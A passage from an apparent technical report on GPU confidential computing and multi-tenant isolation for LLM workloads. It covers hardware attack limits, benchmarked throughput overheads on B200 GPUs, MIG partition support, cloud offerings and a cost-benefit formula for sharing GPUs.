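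Physical attacks are harder to rule out because the operator has the machine. NVIDIA's design is meant to withstand devices that record traffic on PCIe or the CPU's memory bus, but not sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to reach the memory inside. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers attached a homemade device to a server's memory bus and recovered secret keys from confidential machines, including attestation keys for Intel's system. An operator with such a key could forge the attestation that a customer relies on. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious administrator or a compromised hypervisor than against an operator who tampers with the hardware.

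Confidential computing can't stop the operator from cutting the power or the network at any time, which would interrupt the service but wouldn't reveal the data.

### What it costs to serve a model

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they also report high ones.

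| Serving set-up | Ordinary (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, standard software | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs, adapted software | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |

The large loss in the first row comes mainly from how the serving software copies each new token to the CPU. Normally, it copies a token while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy blocks other work, so the GPU has to wait. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU ran within 1% of its normal speed at every load they tried with 256-token answers.

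Each kernel launch also takes longer, because the command to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel. A launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, so

added time per decode step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

In one test, vLLM made about 185 launches per step, and a step normally took 4.51 milliseconds. The formula gives 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step, and the measured figure was 2.28. CUDA graphs can avoid most of this delay. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

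On several GPUs, encrypting the traffic over NVLink adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of it occurs during prefill, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once. This is why the relative overhead in the last row is higher for short answers than for long ones. An answer of 2,048 tokens takes many more decode steps than one of 256, so prefill makes up a smaller share of the total time.

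In confidential mode, a well-configured service should therefore lose about 1 to 3% of its throughput, which agrees with the 98% of normal performance reported in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. If the operator doesn't adapt the software, the loss could exceed a third.

Confidential mode also interferes with several methods for filling idle time. NVIDIA's August 2025 release doesn't support MPS, which DeltaServe relies on. BubbleTea's chunks last at most 50 microseconds, so 12 extra microseconds per launch would add substantial overhead unless BubbleTea could start several chunks with one command. Data moves between the CPU and GPU at about 10 GB/s, so loading a 50 GB KV cache from host memory would take five seconds instead of 0.8. The same bottleneck would slow Harli when it swaps frozen weights in and out.

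### What it costs to train a model

Early estimates of the overhead of confidential training on several GPUs were alarmingly high. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs because NVIDIA had not yet released the software for confidential training across GPUs.

They studied training in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, one such exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each step a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If a training step needs k exchanges, each GPU performs

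4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges, so with four GPUs that is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. Its training steps took 41.6 times as long as without encryption, and the average over all the models was 8.68 times. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to 3.03 times.

The slowdown was much smaller on real hardware. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer in confidential mode than in ordinary mode (15.8 seconds against 13.95). Steps for a mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer. They give the overall slowdown in training as 10 to 13%, but this leaves out their test with 8-bit numbers, in which steps took 24% longer. 8-bit arithmetic is faster, so the encrypted exchanges take up a larger share of each step.

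These tests don't include LoRA, which should have less overhead than full training when the GPUs exchange only the adapter's gradients. A job on a single GPU has no NVLink traffic to encrypt, but its kernel launches still add overhead.

On Hopper, the mode that gives all eight GPUs to one virtual machine leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. This avoids the overhead of encryption, but anyone who can tap the links can read the traffic.

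### MIG partitions and confidential computing

NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for confidential computing covers the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, always as whole GPUs, and doesn't include MIG partitions. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, an undated discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who couldn't turn on both features learned that the combination "is not currently supported".

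NVIDIA designed the H100's version of MIG partly to support confidential computing within partitions, but had not released the necessary driver when Gu and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*. A participant in another forum discussion, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, noticed that NVIDIA's first white paper included several tenants per GPU as a use of confidential computing, while the newer one doesn't. NVIDIA's product page for MIG lists "AI Security: Yes" for Blackwell systems, but this doesn't establish that confidential computing works inside a partition.

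Customers should therefore assume that the operator can read data in a rented partition. Adding encryption later wouldn't necessarily remove the timing signal that Gu and colleagues found, because that signal comes from memory barriers, which the driver would still issue if the data were encrypted.

### What cloud providers offer

Cloud providers rent out whole GPUs for confidential work and parts of GPUs for ordinary work. Google Cloud documents confidential virtual machines with H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested a machine with one whole H100. Lee and colleagues report that Microsoft Azure also offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Azure and Alibaba Cloud rent out virtual GPUs too, and Puzl Cloud has rented out MIG partitions.

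Given NVIDIA's warning about MPS, AWS's advice to use it within a MIG partition is sensible only if all the containers in that partition have the same owner.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends confidential computing to protect model weights while they are in use. On NVIDIA GPUs, confidential computing currently requires using whole GPUs.

### Four cases

A company that fine-tunes and serves its own model can run both jobs on the same GPUs, either in one program or under MPS. It should rent whole GPUs or a whole server so that no other customer shares them. The main remaining risks are slow replies and bugs that mix its users' data, and the cloud operator could still read everything. The company gives up only the capacity that its scheduler reserves for bursts. If it has to keep the operator out, it can use a confidential virtual machine and lose a few percent of its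 serving throughput. It would then have to do without MPS and either run both jobs in one program or let them take turns.

A provider that fine-tunes for one customer while serving another should give each job its own GPU and virtual machine, with separate memory controllers if possible. This is especially important if the fine-tuning customer supplies code. Some timing leaks may remain through shared links, and the provider can still read both customers' data. Separation also makes fine-tuning much slower, because it can't use the idle time on the serving GPUs. In FlexLLM's tests, fine-tuning on separate GPUs reached only 53% of the throughput it had on shared GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 23% with a 32-billion-parameter model. If customers supply only training examples, the provider could instead run its own training code on shared GPUs, provided both customers accept that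 a bug in this code could expose their data.

Someone who rents a MIG partition should make sure that no other customer takes turns using it and that the provider clears the partition's memory before reassigning it. On an H100, a customer in a neighboring partition may still be able to identify a small model and count the tokens in its answers, although batching requests makes the tokens harder to count. MIG suits data whose owner trusts the operator and can tolerate such leaks, but it wastes capacity whenever a partition is idle. If serving has four-sevenths of the SMs and fine-tuning has the rest, fine-tuning can't use serving's idle SMs overnight. Each partition also needs its own copy of the model.

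A laboratory with unreleased weights should use whole servers with no other customers, preferably its own. On rented servers, it should add confidential computing and assign all of a server's GPUs to one virtual machine. Insiders, sophisticated physical attacks and malicious code in the laboratory's own software remain risks. Timing channels are usually too slow to carry the weights, but even the slow channel through host memory could send an encryption key within seconds, which is another reason not to share the server. Without other customers, GPUs sit idle when the laboratory doesn't have enough jobs to fill them. Confidential computing on B200s also reduces serving throughput by a few percent and makes training steps take 11 to 24% longer.

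### Is it worth sharing with strangers?

Sharing GPUs is risky because a leak of prompts or weights can cost far more than the hardware that sharing saves, and customers can't check the isolation themselves. Researchers have also repeatedly found leaks between parts of a GPU that were supposed to be separate. However, idle GPUs cost money every hour, and the known timing attacks on tenants who aren't helping the attacker reveal only limited facts, often under conditions that favor the attacker.

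Both arguments can be right for different customers. Sharing makes financial sense if

S > p × L + c

where S is the yearly saving, p the probability of a damaging leak in a year, L the loss it would cause, and c the yearly cost of extra protection such as clearing memory and testing.

FlexLLM's results allow a rough estimate of S. With the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning ran at 7,200 tokens per second on four shared GPUs, and at 3,800 when one of the four was reserved for it. To match the shared rate, the operator would need about 0.9 more GPUs, assuming that speed rises in proportion to their number. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, S would be about $15,800 a year. If a leak would cost $10 million and extra protection were free, sharing would pay only if the probability of a leak were below 0.16% a year. If a leak would cost $100,000, the limit would be 16%.

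With the 32-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 13.6 GPUs on top of 16, worth about $238,000 a year. For a $10 million loss, the limit is 2.4%. Larger savings justify more risk, but these figures hold only if the load stays the same all year and the baseline used its separate GPUs well.

The attack studies show that attacks can work but don't measure how often anyone tries them, so they don't provide a value for p. An operator can reduce p considerably by refusing to run customers' code, since most of the attacks depend on running a program on or beside the victim's GPU. The saving also depends on what other work the operator has. If its own fine-tuning or offline inference can fill the idle time, sharing with outside customers saves almost nothing, and even a small risk outweighs the saving.
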